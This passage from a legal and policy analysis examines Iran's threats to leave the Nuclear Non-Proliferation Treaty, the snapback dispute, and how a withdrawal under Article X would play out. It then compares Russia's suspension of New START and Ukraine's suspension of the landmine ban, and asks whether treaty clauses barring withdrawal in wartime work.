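A protocol that satisfied Iran would probably need more than the IAEA can offer. The agency can provide protective equipment, agree on routes and restrict who sees sensitive information, but it cannot promise that nobody will bomb a site during or after a visit. Only the United States and Israel can do that. They could promise not to strike while inspectors and Iranian technicians were at work, much as Russia and Ukraine have to hold their fire when agency staff change over at Zaporizhzhya. Iran would first have to agree to discuss such a plan, but in November 2026 it told the agency that even discussions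 on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

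## Iran's threats to leave the NPT

Iranian officials have threatened to leave the NPT since at least 2018, but as of early December 2026 Iran had not given notice of withdrawal. While it remains a member, it needs a legal excuse for keeping inspectors out. If it gave notice, its membership and its safeguards agreement would both end three months later, and it would no longer need one.

### Sanctions, Soleimani and the June 2025 attacks

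In April 2018 Ali Shamkhani, then secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran might leave the treaty if the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran had limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump left the deal the following month and restored American sanctions in stages, but Iran stayed in the treaty. A year later the United States moved to cut off Iran's remaining oil exports, and Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said leaving the treaty was one of many options.

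The United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January 2020. Two days later Iran announced that it would no longer observe the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on enrichment. On 14 January Britain, France and Germany began the deal's dispute procedure, which could have brought Iran's case before the UN Security Council. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied on 20 January that Iran would leave the NPT if they sent the case there. His threat was aimed at that referral, though the killing had already raised tensions. The three European governments did not push the procedure forward, and Iran stayed in the NPT.

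Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. Three days later Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, confirmed that members of parliament were preparing a withdrawal bill. After the American strikes, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the strikes had "severely questioned the NPT", as Kwong (2025) reports in *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*. On 25 June parliament instead passed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Kwong, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thought this law could be a prelude to withdrawal. So far it has served more as a substitute, because it keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites without the consequences of leaving the treaty.

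### Snapback

Britain, France and Germany invoked a procedure known as snapback at the Security Council on 28 August 2025. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in 2015 to endorse the nuclear deal, had ended six earlier resolutions on Iran. It also let any participant in the deal notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions relief. If it adopted none, the six earlier resolutions would apply again.

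This reversed the usual effect of a veto, because a permanent member could bring sanctions back by vetoing the continuation of relief, and Russia and China could not veto their return. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the relief. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline also got four votes. The Europeans and the United States treat the six resolutions as having been in force since the end of September.

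Iran, Russia and China deny that snapback had any legal effect. They argue that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in October 2023, and had not completed its dispute procedure. They therefore consider the notification void and say resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025.

The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, because it made the procedure depend on what a participant "believes" and set no condition about that participant's own record. The three governments had also stayed in the deal, unlike the United States, which had left it before attempting snapback in 2020. Most Council members refused to recognise that attempt. The objection still has some basis, since a party that has broken a bargain is usually in a poor position to enforce it, and no court has ruled on the point.

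Iranian lawmakers began drafting a withdrawal bill when the Europeans sent their notification, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said in late September that Iran had no intention of leaving the treaty. The Europeans had done roughly what Zarif warned them against in 2020, but Iran did not carry out his threat to withdraw.

### The bills of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 28 March, the lawmaker Malek Shariati introduced a bill on "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation". Flatoff lists its three parts: withdrawal from the NPT, repeal of the Iranian law that implemented the 2015 deal, and support for new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Iranian media reported that the bill would proceed with "triple urgency", parliament's fastest procedure. But parliament had not met in person since the bombing began.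 Meanwhile, Iran was sending five working papers to the NPT's review conference in New York, and the conference made Iran one of its several dozen vice-presidents.

In August, Iranian lawmakers again raised the idea of leaving the NPT. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, called withdrawal the "best response" to increased American economic pressure, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026).

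The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September. Eleven days later another lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted a triple-urgency proposal to withdraw from the NPT to parliament's presiding board. He argued that after two rounds of attack, membership brought Iran nothing but harm, the Egyptian news site Veto reported in *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

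Kolotilin (2026) reports in *В Иране заявили о рассмотрении возможного выхода из ДНЯО* that on 29 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, promised that parliament would debate the bill on the day it was formally introduced. His wording implies that nobody had yet formally introduced the bill, although its sponsor had marked it as extremely urgent.

In November the statements came from higher up:

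- On 1 November Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported a warning to that effect from Mohsen Rezaei, the current secretary of the Supreme National Security Council.
- On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees Iran's supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).
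- On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, announced that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the leadership decided to leave.

By then parliament had nine drafts on withdrawal, according to the lawmaker Mojtaba Zolnouri, cited in Vesti.az's *Меджлис Ирана рассмотрит девять проектов о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026). On the day of Azizi's announcement, Baghaei told reporters that Iran had not decided to withdraw.

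### Who can decide

Parliament cannot take Iran out of the treaty by itself. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, can veto any bill parliament passes. The Supreme National Security Council makes the decision, and the supreme leader has the final say. In an interview carried by the Azerbaijani site Haqqin.az in *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026), Azizi also described withdrawal as a decision for the state as a whole, for which parliament would supply "legal cover".

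Only a notice from the government, not a law, could start the three-month period. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can ask for proof of authority if the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has not signed the notice. An Iranian vote for withdrawal would be a strong signal, but it would not change Iran's obligations.

Members of parliament risk little by sponsoring a withdrawal bill, and parliament has been able to keep nine in reserve because none takes effect without a decision by another body. A statement by Mohsen Rezaei matters more because he runs that body's staff. In September he told Al Jazeera that Iran had made no decision and that any decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

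### The reasons Iranian officials give

The officials who favour leaving argue that Iran has kept its side of the treaty and received nothing for it. Zolnouri also claimed that information from IAEA inspections helps Iran's enemies choose targets. In October a reporter asked Baghaei whether the foreign ministry meant to use the withdrawal bill as leverage against the agency. He answered that the debate was very serious, and that Iran had been attacked militarily despite fully observing the treaty since 1970 (Sputnik's Persian service, in *بقائی* (2026)). Iran was attacked, but the Board's finding of non-compliance contradicts the claim of full observance.

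Officials who want Iran to stay in the treaty, or at least to wait before leaving, usually point to its stated opposition to nuclear weapons. Mohsen Rezaei told Al Jazeera that Iran remained committed to the religious decree against them issued by its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, though he added that "we do not know what will happen in the future". Pezeshkian argued on 13 September that Iran would not have joined the NPT if it had wanted the bomb, as Press TV reported in *Pezeshkian* (2026). This is weak evidence about the present government, because Iran ratified the treaty under the shah, nine years before the revolution. Its decision to remain after two rounds of bombing is somewhat better evidence, but Iran could no longer cite its membership if it left.

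Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, gave a franker reason in September. He said that Iran would not withdraw because senior officials had directed it not to, and that in his own opinion it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that even debating withdrawal in parliament could harm the country, and that announcing it might drive China and Russia away from Iran to varying degrees.

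Building a bomb before leaving the treaty has a strategic logic. A state that leaves first alerts its enemies and is exposed to attack for at least three months without a bomb that might deter them. Legally, though, this is the worst order Iran could choose. Iran would have to make the weapon while still a member, in breach of Article II, and withdrawing later would not undo that breach. Iran would also find it very hard to present its withdrawal as an honest response to the attacks. Ardestani was speaking for himself, and his remark is not evidence of government policy.

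### Why analysts think Iran has stayed

Analysts mostly think Iran gains more from threatening to leave the treaty than it would from leaving. Rahman Ghahremanpour, a Tehran-based analyst, told DW that talk of withdrawal is mainly meant to win concessions from Washington and especially from European governments. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, also sees the threat as leverage, because other countries would almost certainly interpret an actual withdrawal as a step towards building a bomb or keeping that option open.

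Iran's threats to leave the treaty have probably lost force through repetition. The United States left the nuclear deal, the Europeans restored UN sanctions, Israel and the United States bombed Iran twice, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iranian officials had threatened to withdraw over most of these steps, but Iran stayed in the treaty after each one. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Iran would not carry out its next threat either. That may be why lawmakers now stress how quickly they could act.

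Shahin Modarres, a security researcher in Rome, argues that Iran already has most of what withdrawal could give it, because it limits inspections and keeps others uncertain about its uranium while formally remaining a party to the treaty. He says leaving would turn "a dispute over compliance into an explicit declaration of intent".

Russia and China give Iran another reason to stay in the NPT. Both voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council and both reject snapback, but neither supports withdrawal, according to Melnikova's article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (2026). Both are recognised nuclear powers under the treaty and have little interest in another country acquiring the bomb. They can also defend Iran much more easily as a member in dispute with the IAEA than as a state that has left. In November Trump said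 that at a summit in Shenzhen he had discussed preventing an Iranian bomb with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Asked whether Iran needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear policy, Baghaei replied that it consulted both but made its own decisions on national security (Sputnik's Chinese service, *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, 2026).

Russia also has practical leverage over Iran because it supplies fuel to the Bushehr power plant. Article III(2) of the NPT forbids members to provide nuclear fuel to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. If Iran left the treaty and its safeguards agreement ended, Russia could lawfully send fuel only after Iran accepted some other form of inspection at the plant.

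Fear of another attack may be the strongest reason against withdrawal. Bayat thinks that leaving could raise the risk of military action, and the notice period would give Israel and the United States three months to decide whether to attack. Iranians who want to leave can fairly reply that staying in the treaty did not protect the country in June 2025 or February 2026. But an attack during the notice period might have more foreign support than the earlier ones did. Kwong also points out that Saudi Arabia has promised to match any Iranian bomb, so withdrawal could leave Iran with a new nuclear rival.

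The pressure on Iran to decide whether to leave the NPT eased somewhat in November. The American midterm elections seemed to make another full-scale attack less likely for the time being, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei had tied withdrawal to renewed hostilities, so a quieter period gives Iran a reason to keep waiting.

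### Applying Article X to Iran

Kwong believes Iran has a "fairly straightforward case" under the withdrawal clause, because it can cite the attacks on its nuclear programme as an extreme threat to its security. He expects many governments that opposed the strikes to sympathise with Iran or at least not object. Evans already considered an Iranian withdrawal defensible in 2021, when the strongest event Iran could cite was the killing of Soleimani.

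The strength of Iran's case for leaving the treaty depends on which events it cites in its withdrawal notice. The strikes of June 2025 and February 2026 are its best grounds, because they were completed attacks on a nuclear programme under inspection.

The other events that have prompted Iran's threats are weaker grounds for withdrawal. American sanctions may have hurt Iran badly, but their link to the treaty's subject is doubtful. Snapback and the Board's report are certainly related to that subject, but both were responses to Iran's own nuclear conduct, so citing them would be as circular as North Korea's complaint about a special inspection in 1993.

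A well-drafted Iranian notice would therefore cite only the strikes. Iranian politicians have made that case harder to argue by threatening to leave over many other grievances. Critics could quote the statements of 2018 and 2020 as evidence that the government had wanted to withdraw for years and was using the bombing as a pretext. Iran could answer that it stayed in the treaty after each of those earlier provocations, which suggests that it did not consider them sufficient grounds for withdrawal.

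The main opposing argument is that a state in non-compliance may not use withdrawal to escape its breach. Iran can remedy the breach that the Board found in June 2025 only by explaining the undeclared uranium to inspectors, and withdrawal would end the agreement that lets them ask about it, so Iran would profit from its own wrong. An analogous rule in the general law of treaties bars a state from relying on a fundamental change of circumstances that its own breach produced, and Iran's secrecy arguably helped to bring on the attacks.

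The analogy is strained, because the decision to use force belonged to Israel and the United States. Article X also contains no exception for states in breach. If it did, a majority of the Board could stop a country from leaving by voting to find it in breach, and the country could not contest the vote in any court.

Iran's right to withdraw therefore looks sound if it cites the strikes and gives three months' notice. The objection about non-compliance matters more for the consequences of withdrawal, because it gives other governments a good reason to hold Iran to account for what it did as a member.

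### From the day of notice to day 90

If Iran's foreign minister sent notice on 1 January 2027, the three months would end on 1 April, 90 days later.

The most urgent concern would be the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% that Iran had when the bombing began on 13 June 2025. It contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is one for every 42 kg of the material. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, a goal based on how fast a state could turn highly enriched uranium into weapon components.

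| Day | Date | Days since 13 June 2025 | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 January 2027 | 567 | Still a party; owes access and its overdue report on the bombed sites |
| 30 | 31 January | 597 | Unchanged; one full detection period has passed since notice |
| 60 | 2 March | 627 | Unchanged; a second has passed |
| 90 | 1 April | 657 | Withdrawal takes effect; the safeguards agreement ends |

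Inspectors have not verified this uranium since the attacks. On the day Iran gave notice of withdrawal, the gap would already be almost nineteen months, against the agency's goal of one month. The three-month notice period would lengthen it by about a sixth. If inspectors had been checking the uranium every month up to the day of notice, the period would have given them three more chances to find something missing before their rights ran out. The notice would then have given other states a warning and time to respond, as its drafters hoped.

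Iran may not have diverted anything, but the agency would learn nothing about the stockpile from 90 days' notice of withdrawal unless Iran also gave inspectors access. Ten significant quantities could still be under rubble at Isfahan on day 90, or could have been moved before Iran gave notice.

Notice of withdrawal would still change several things. Inspectors would lose their right to enter Bushehr, the one site Iran opened to them in the autumn of 2026, where the reactor's spent fuel contains plutonium. From 1 April, Iran's refusals to admit inspectors elsewhere would no longer be new breaches. Other governments would also have a deadline to work to, which could help or do harm.

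The Security Council promised in resolution 1887 to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay. The Board could demand urgent action and make new findings until day 90 of the notice period, as it did with North Korea in 1993. Kwong calls the period a "last-ditch chance" for negotiations and proposes that the European governments prepare for it. Iran might ship out part of its highly enriched uranium, and in return the United States and Israel might promise not to attack as long as Iran stayed in the treaty and met its obligations. Iran could accept such a bargain at any time before 1 April, because a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect.

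That possibility makes a notice of withdrawal the strongest form of the threat Iran has been making since 2018, and also the most dangerous for Iran. If Israel and the United States believed that Iran would move towards a bomb once the inspectors' rights ended on day 90, they would have a reason to strike before then. Their uncertainty about where the uranium was could make them more or less likely to do so.

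### What would still bind Iran afterwards

From day 90 Iran would be free of the NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and of the general duty to accept safeguards. Some narrower obligations would remain.

*Older safeguards agreements.* Iran concluded two agreements with the IAEA before its NPT safeguards agreement. A 1967 project agreement is for the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor that the United States supplied. A 1969 agreement among Iran, the United States and the IAEA covers items transferred under American-Iranian nuclear cooperation. Article 23 of the NPT safeguards agreement suspends safeguards under such agreements only while the NPT agreement is in force, so they should resume if it ends.

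The reactor agreement is more likely to matter. The IAEA's model also provides that a state's promise not to use agency-assisted projects for military purposes continues throughout, so that promise would never have lapsed. The 1969 agreement served a cooperation arrangement that ended decades ago, and its revival is doubtful. Neither agreement would cover the enrichment plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, or the 440.9 kg of uranium. Neither covers Bushehr, where construction began in 1975, after the NPT agreement took effect. At best, inspectors would keep a legal right to inspect one research reactor and the material connected with it, and they would still need Iran to let them in.

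If snapback was valid, Iran would still have much wider duties under Security Council resolutions. Resolution 1737 of 2006 requires it to suspend enrichment and to give the IAEA the access it requests to verify this and settle outstanding questions. These duties come from the UN Charter, so withdrawal from the NPT would not end them. Resolution 1929 of 2010 is a less secure basis for Iran's duties, because part of it orders Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement, and Iran could argue that the agreement no longer existed. However, the Council used similar language about North Korea after that country announced its withdrawal.

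The dispute over snapback would matter more after a withdrawal than it does now. While Iran is a member of the treaty, its safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a right to inspect, whether or not the old Security Council resolutions are in force. Once the 90-day withdrawal notice expired, those resolutions would be the only existing legal basis for inspections across the whole country. If Iran, Russia and China are right that snapback failed, the Council would need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

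If Iran withdrew, the IAEA Board's finding of June 2025 would stand, and Iran would remain responsible for any breach it committed before its withdrawal took effect. The IAEA could also argue that Iran still owed the special report on its bombed sites, because that duty arose when the damage occurred and the law of treaties preserves legal situations created before a withdrawal. Iran would answer that the duty to report ended with the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's argument seems stronger for material that existed while the agreement was in force, but it would not give inspectors the right to examine anything Iran produced later.

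## Two wartime suspensions of arms treaties: Russia and New START, Ukraine and the landmine ban

Like Iran, Russia and Ukraine have each stopped carrying out an arms treaty during a war without withdrawing from it. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023. Ukraine suspended the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines in July 2025, the same month Iran's president signed his country's law on inspections. Both treaties provide for withdrawal but not for suspension. Only New START let a party leave during a war, so the two cases offer a rough test of whether it helps to lock states into a treaty in wartime.

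### Russia's reasons

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed each country eighteen on-site inspections a year. They also exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and met in a joint commission. Either could withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving three months' notice, which would have ended the treaty because it had only two parties.

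The United States and Russia had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, well before the suspension. When the United States gave notice in August 2022 of an inspection at a Russian site, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. Russia argued that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, but said it was "fully committed" to the treaty. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023 the US State Department concluded that Russia had breached the treaty both by refusing inspections and by calling off the meeting.

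President Vladimir Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, three days before the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia Suspends START Treaty* gives two grounds from the general law of treaties. The ministry claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that the United States was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, whereas the treaty's preamble refers to mutual trust. It also claimed a material breach, alleging that the United States had removed more than 100 weapons from the count by renaming them or converting them in ways Russia could not check.

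The ministry's complaint about inspections is the closest parallel to Iran. It accused the United States of helping Ukraine to attack Russian facilities covered by the treaty, and called the American demand for access to them "utterly cynical". Putin made the same point, saying that NATO experts had helped to prepare Ukrainian drone attacks on bomber bases. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Russia suspends nuclear arms pact* reported that he called NATO's appeal for inspections a "theater of the absurd".

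Russia had an argument for refusing inspections that Iran lacks. New START inspectors in Russia were American, so Russia would have been showing its bomber bases to officials of the government it accused of helping to target them. Inspectors in Iran come from the IAEA, which, as far as the evidence shows, has not helped anyone bomb the country.

But New START already let a state temporarily exempt a facility from inspection. The United States held that this provision covered only specific conditions at a specific facility, and that Russia had named no such conditions. A base that drones had just hit might well have qualified. Russia had exempted all its facilities subject to inspection in August 2022, four months before drones first struck its main bomber base at Engels, so the strikes cannot explain why it first refused inspections.

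Russia's legal grounds were not strong either. It could hardly rely on a change of circumstances that it had largely caused by invading Ukraine in violation of the UN Charter. The complaint about renamed weapons was more serious because it concerned the treaty's central limits. But the ministry itself described the complaint as an old one, and Russia had agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years.

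### The American reply and the end of the treaty

Russia suspended only some of its obligations. It promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Inspections, data exchanges and meetings of the joint commission stopped. The Arms Control Association's *Putin's Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* called these steps a major violation of the treaty.

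Russia's last declaration, dated 1 September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. After that, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise.

The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and maintained that Russia was still bound, so that every notification Russia failed to send was a further breach. It did not suspend the treaty itself. It took countermeasures instead, which it described as proportionate and reversible:

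- In March 2023 it withheld its half-yearly data on nuclear forces, though it published the totals voluntarily in May.
- In June it stopped its day-to-day notifications and its data on missile test flights, and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023).
- It also suspended the visas of Russian inspectors, as Coote (2023) reported in *U.S. retaliates over Russia's suspension of New START Treaty*.

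If the United States had accepted Russia's suspension as valid, neither country would have owed the other any data. By taking countermeasures instead, the United States could withhold the same information and still hold Russia responsible for a breach. This method suits a treaty in which both sides exchange the same kind of information. It is much less useful against Iran, because the IAEA does not send Iran inventories that the agency could withhold in return.

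On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The White House press secretary said the idea sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) declared both countries free to choose their next steps.

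Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

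Russia had said it could reverse its suspension if the United States worked towards "general de-escalation". That condition is about as open-ended as the ones in Iran's law, and Russia never lifted the suspension. For its last three years the treaty had no working means of verification, and no court ruled on which side was right.

Russia kept to New START's limits but stopped taking part in its verification. Iran's position is similar, since it says it honours the ban on nuclear weapons but keeps inspectors from its uranium. The loss of verification is probably more serious in Iran's case. Satellite images can show missile silos and submarines in port, though not the number of warheads on each missile, but they cannot show enriched uranium in a tunnel.

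### Ukraine and the landmine ban

The landmine ban, or Ottawa Convention, commits its parties "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Ukraine ratified it in 2005. Russia never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. According to *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025), the ministry argued that the convention had put the country in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself.

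Leaving the convention is easy in peacetime. Article 20 requires six months' notice and a full explanation, but sets no threshold for how serious the reasons must be. Under Article 20(3), however, if a departing state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out, "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict".

The clause applies if a state is at war when its notice period ends, even if it gave notice in peacetime. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. If Russia had attacked Poland on 19 February, Poland would have had to fight the war without anti-personnel mines.

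President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the convention on 29 June 2025, but under Article 20(3) a withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. On 11 July parliament received a bill to suspend the convention instead, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine withdraws from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention as Parliament passes law*, whose headline mistakenly calls the suspension a withdrawal. Ukrinform reported that the law would also make it easier for Ukraine to obtain military aid from states outside the convention.

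The one-sentence formal notice states that Ukraine has suspended the landmine convention as of 17 July 2025 "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention" (United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025)). The law bases the suspension on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances (Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025)).

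According to the bill, Ukraine had joined the landmine ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. Ukraine therefore could not have foreseen a war with Russia, and the invasion had removed an essential basis of its consent. The suspension was to last until the end of the war. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) describes Ukraine as the first state to refuse the convention's obligations during an ongoing conflict.

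### How the other parties and lawyers responded

At their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the convention's parties affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to stay engaged. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* describes the negotiations as challenging. The statement carries legal weight as an agreement among the parties on what the treaty means. NPT members have never given so clear an answer about North Korea.

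By August 2026 Ukraine had neither rescinded the suspension nor filed a notice of withdrawal, according to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reported that Canada, which hosted the signing of the ban, still rejected the suspension in December 2026.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) makes the most detailed legal criticism, based mainly on the convention's text. The words "under any circumstances" include war, and the convention allows no reservations, so a party cannot make an exception for itself. Ukraine may not have foreseen this particular war, but it accepted the ban knowing that it might one day be at war. This is a good answer to Ukraine's argument, since a state can hardly call war an unforeseen change when the treaty it signed was written to apply in war.

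Human Rights Watch also argues that Article 62 cannot apply in wartime, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes the outbreak of hostilities. This argument is less convincing, because Article 73 leaves questions about war open and does not stop a state from relying on its other rights. The International Law Commission's articles on war and treaties preserve fundamental change of circumstances as a separate ground, and in the *Racke* case the European Court of Justice accepted that a war could be such a change.

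Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* considers and rejects other ways for Ukraine to get out of its obligations under the convention. Ukraine cannot cite Russia's use of mines as a material breach, because Russia is not a party to the convention and so could not have breached it. Even if Russia were a party, the Vienna Convention would not let Ukraine suspend a treaty's humanitarian protections in response to a breach.

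The Commission's articles lead to much the same result, because Article 4 gives priority to the convention's own wording on war. Ukraine is plainly the victim of an unlawful attack, so its best argument is Article 14, on suspension in self-defence. But that article is subject to the Commission's general test, under which treaties meant to govern the conduct of war tend to survive.

The timing and form of Ukraine's notice also count against its plea. Ukraine kept treating the ban as binding long after the change it complained of. Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014 and began the full-scale invasion in 2022, yet in 2023 Ukraine promised to investigate reports that its forces had fired banned mines around the city of Izium, which made sense only if the ban still applied. The Vienna Convention asks a state to give reasons and normally to wait three months for objections. Ukraine gave no reasons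 in its notice and backdated the suspension by a day.

Ukraine had a much better grievance than Russia because it had not caused the change it complained of, but the text of its treaty made suspension harder to justify. New START did not mention war, while the landmine ban covers it twice, in the words "under any circumstances" and in Article 20(3).

It is uncertain how far Ukraine has acted on its suspension of the landmine ban. Mine Action Review accuses it of "the most serious violations in the history of the Convention" by using, producing and stockpiling mines, though it notes that Russia's use is far greater. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026), from June, is more cautious and refers to "possible use". It also criticizes Ukraine for giving no update on the investigation it promised in 2023. Like Russia with New START, Ukraine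 still carries out the parts of the treaty that suit it. It has continued to clear minefields, and cleared much more land in 2025 than in 2024.

### Wartime bars and the NPT

In 2017, most of the world's governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a complete ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined. It has a similar withdrawal clause. Article 17(3) sets a notice period of twelve months, but a state that is party to an armed conflict when that period ends remains bound "until it is no longer party to an armed conflict".

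| Treaty | What a departing state must cite | Notice | If it is at war when the notice runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | It leaves |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Its reasons, whatever they are | 6 months | It stays bound until the conflict ends |
| New START (2010) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | The treaty ends |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Extraordinary events | 12 months | It stays bound until it is out of the conflict |

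The 2017 treaty combines the NPT's condition for withdrawal with the landmine ban's restriction. The result is a little odd, because a state under attack could satisfy the extraordinary events clause more easily than any other state but would not be allowed to leave.

The NPT contains no similar rule, although its drafters could have copied one from the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under those conventions, a state at war that renounces them remains bound until peace. The omission is good evidence that a state at war may leave the NPT on ordinary notice.

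The NPT also lacks the phrase "under any circumstances", so the December 2025 decision on landmines does not directly apply to Iran. But Iran has less excuse for a suspension than Ukraine in one respect, because Iran has always been free to withdraw. Ukraine could say that suspension was its only way out of a ban it believed was leading to Ukrainian deaths.

### Whether a bar on wartime exit works

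One argument for barring withdrawal during a war is that a ban on a weapon is worth little if a state can drop it as soon as the weapon would be useful. A bar also removes a temptation for governments that start wars, since they cannot cite the fighting a few months later to leave a treaty.

The landmine ban's bar on wartime withdrawal, Article 20(3), has had a modest benefit. Without it, Ukraine would probably have filed a notice in July 2025 and left by the following January. Ukraine is still a party, other parties can still hold it to the convention, and it still has a duty to clear mines. But the bar did not stop Ukraine from claiming that the convention no longer applied to it or, if Mine Action Review is right, from using mines.

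The bar can hurt the victim of an attack, because the attacker influences how long the victim stays bound. Russia can lay as many mines as it likes, and by fighting on it also keeps Ukraine in the convention. Under a similar clause in the NPT, Israel and the United States could have kept Iran from leaving by continuing to bomb it. Some governments would see that as an advantage, but it would make the treaty harder to defend as a fair bargain.

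It can also be hard to say when a conflict is over. Suppose the NPT kept its three months' notice but also had a wartime bar on withdrawal. If Iran had given notice on 25 June 2025, the day after the ceasefire, the period would have ended on 25 September, between the two wars, and Iran would have left if the ceasefire counted as the end of the conflict. If it had given notice on 1 January 2026, the period would have ended on 1 April, a month after the second war began, and Iran would have stayed bound.

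North Korea would have been an even harder case. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had barred withdrawal during wartime, North Korea's 1993 claim that the United States was still a belligerent could have been used to argue against letting it leave.

A common objection to barring withdrawal during war is that states will suspend the treaty instead. Ukraine's change of course between 29 June and 11 July 2025 fits this explanation. But Russia and Iran both chose suspension during a war when they could have withdrawn, so a bar may add to the pressure to suspend but is not the only reason states do it. Suspension also appeals to governments because it sounds temporary, keeps the benefits of membership, and provokes less alarm than withdrawal.

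A bar on wartime withdrawal may also encourage states to leave early. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine ban in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia, and they gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. They could not safely wait for a crisis because, under Article 20(3), a war that broke out during the six-month notice period would have kept them in the treaty until it ended.

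The bar was probably not the main cause, though. These governments would have wanted to leave well before a war under almost any exit clause, because mines are most useful to a defender when laid before the enemy arrives, and an army needs time to buy them and train with them.

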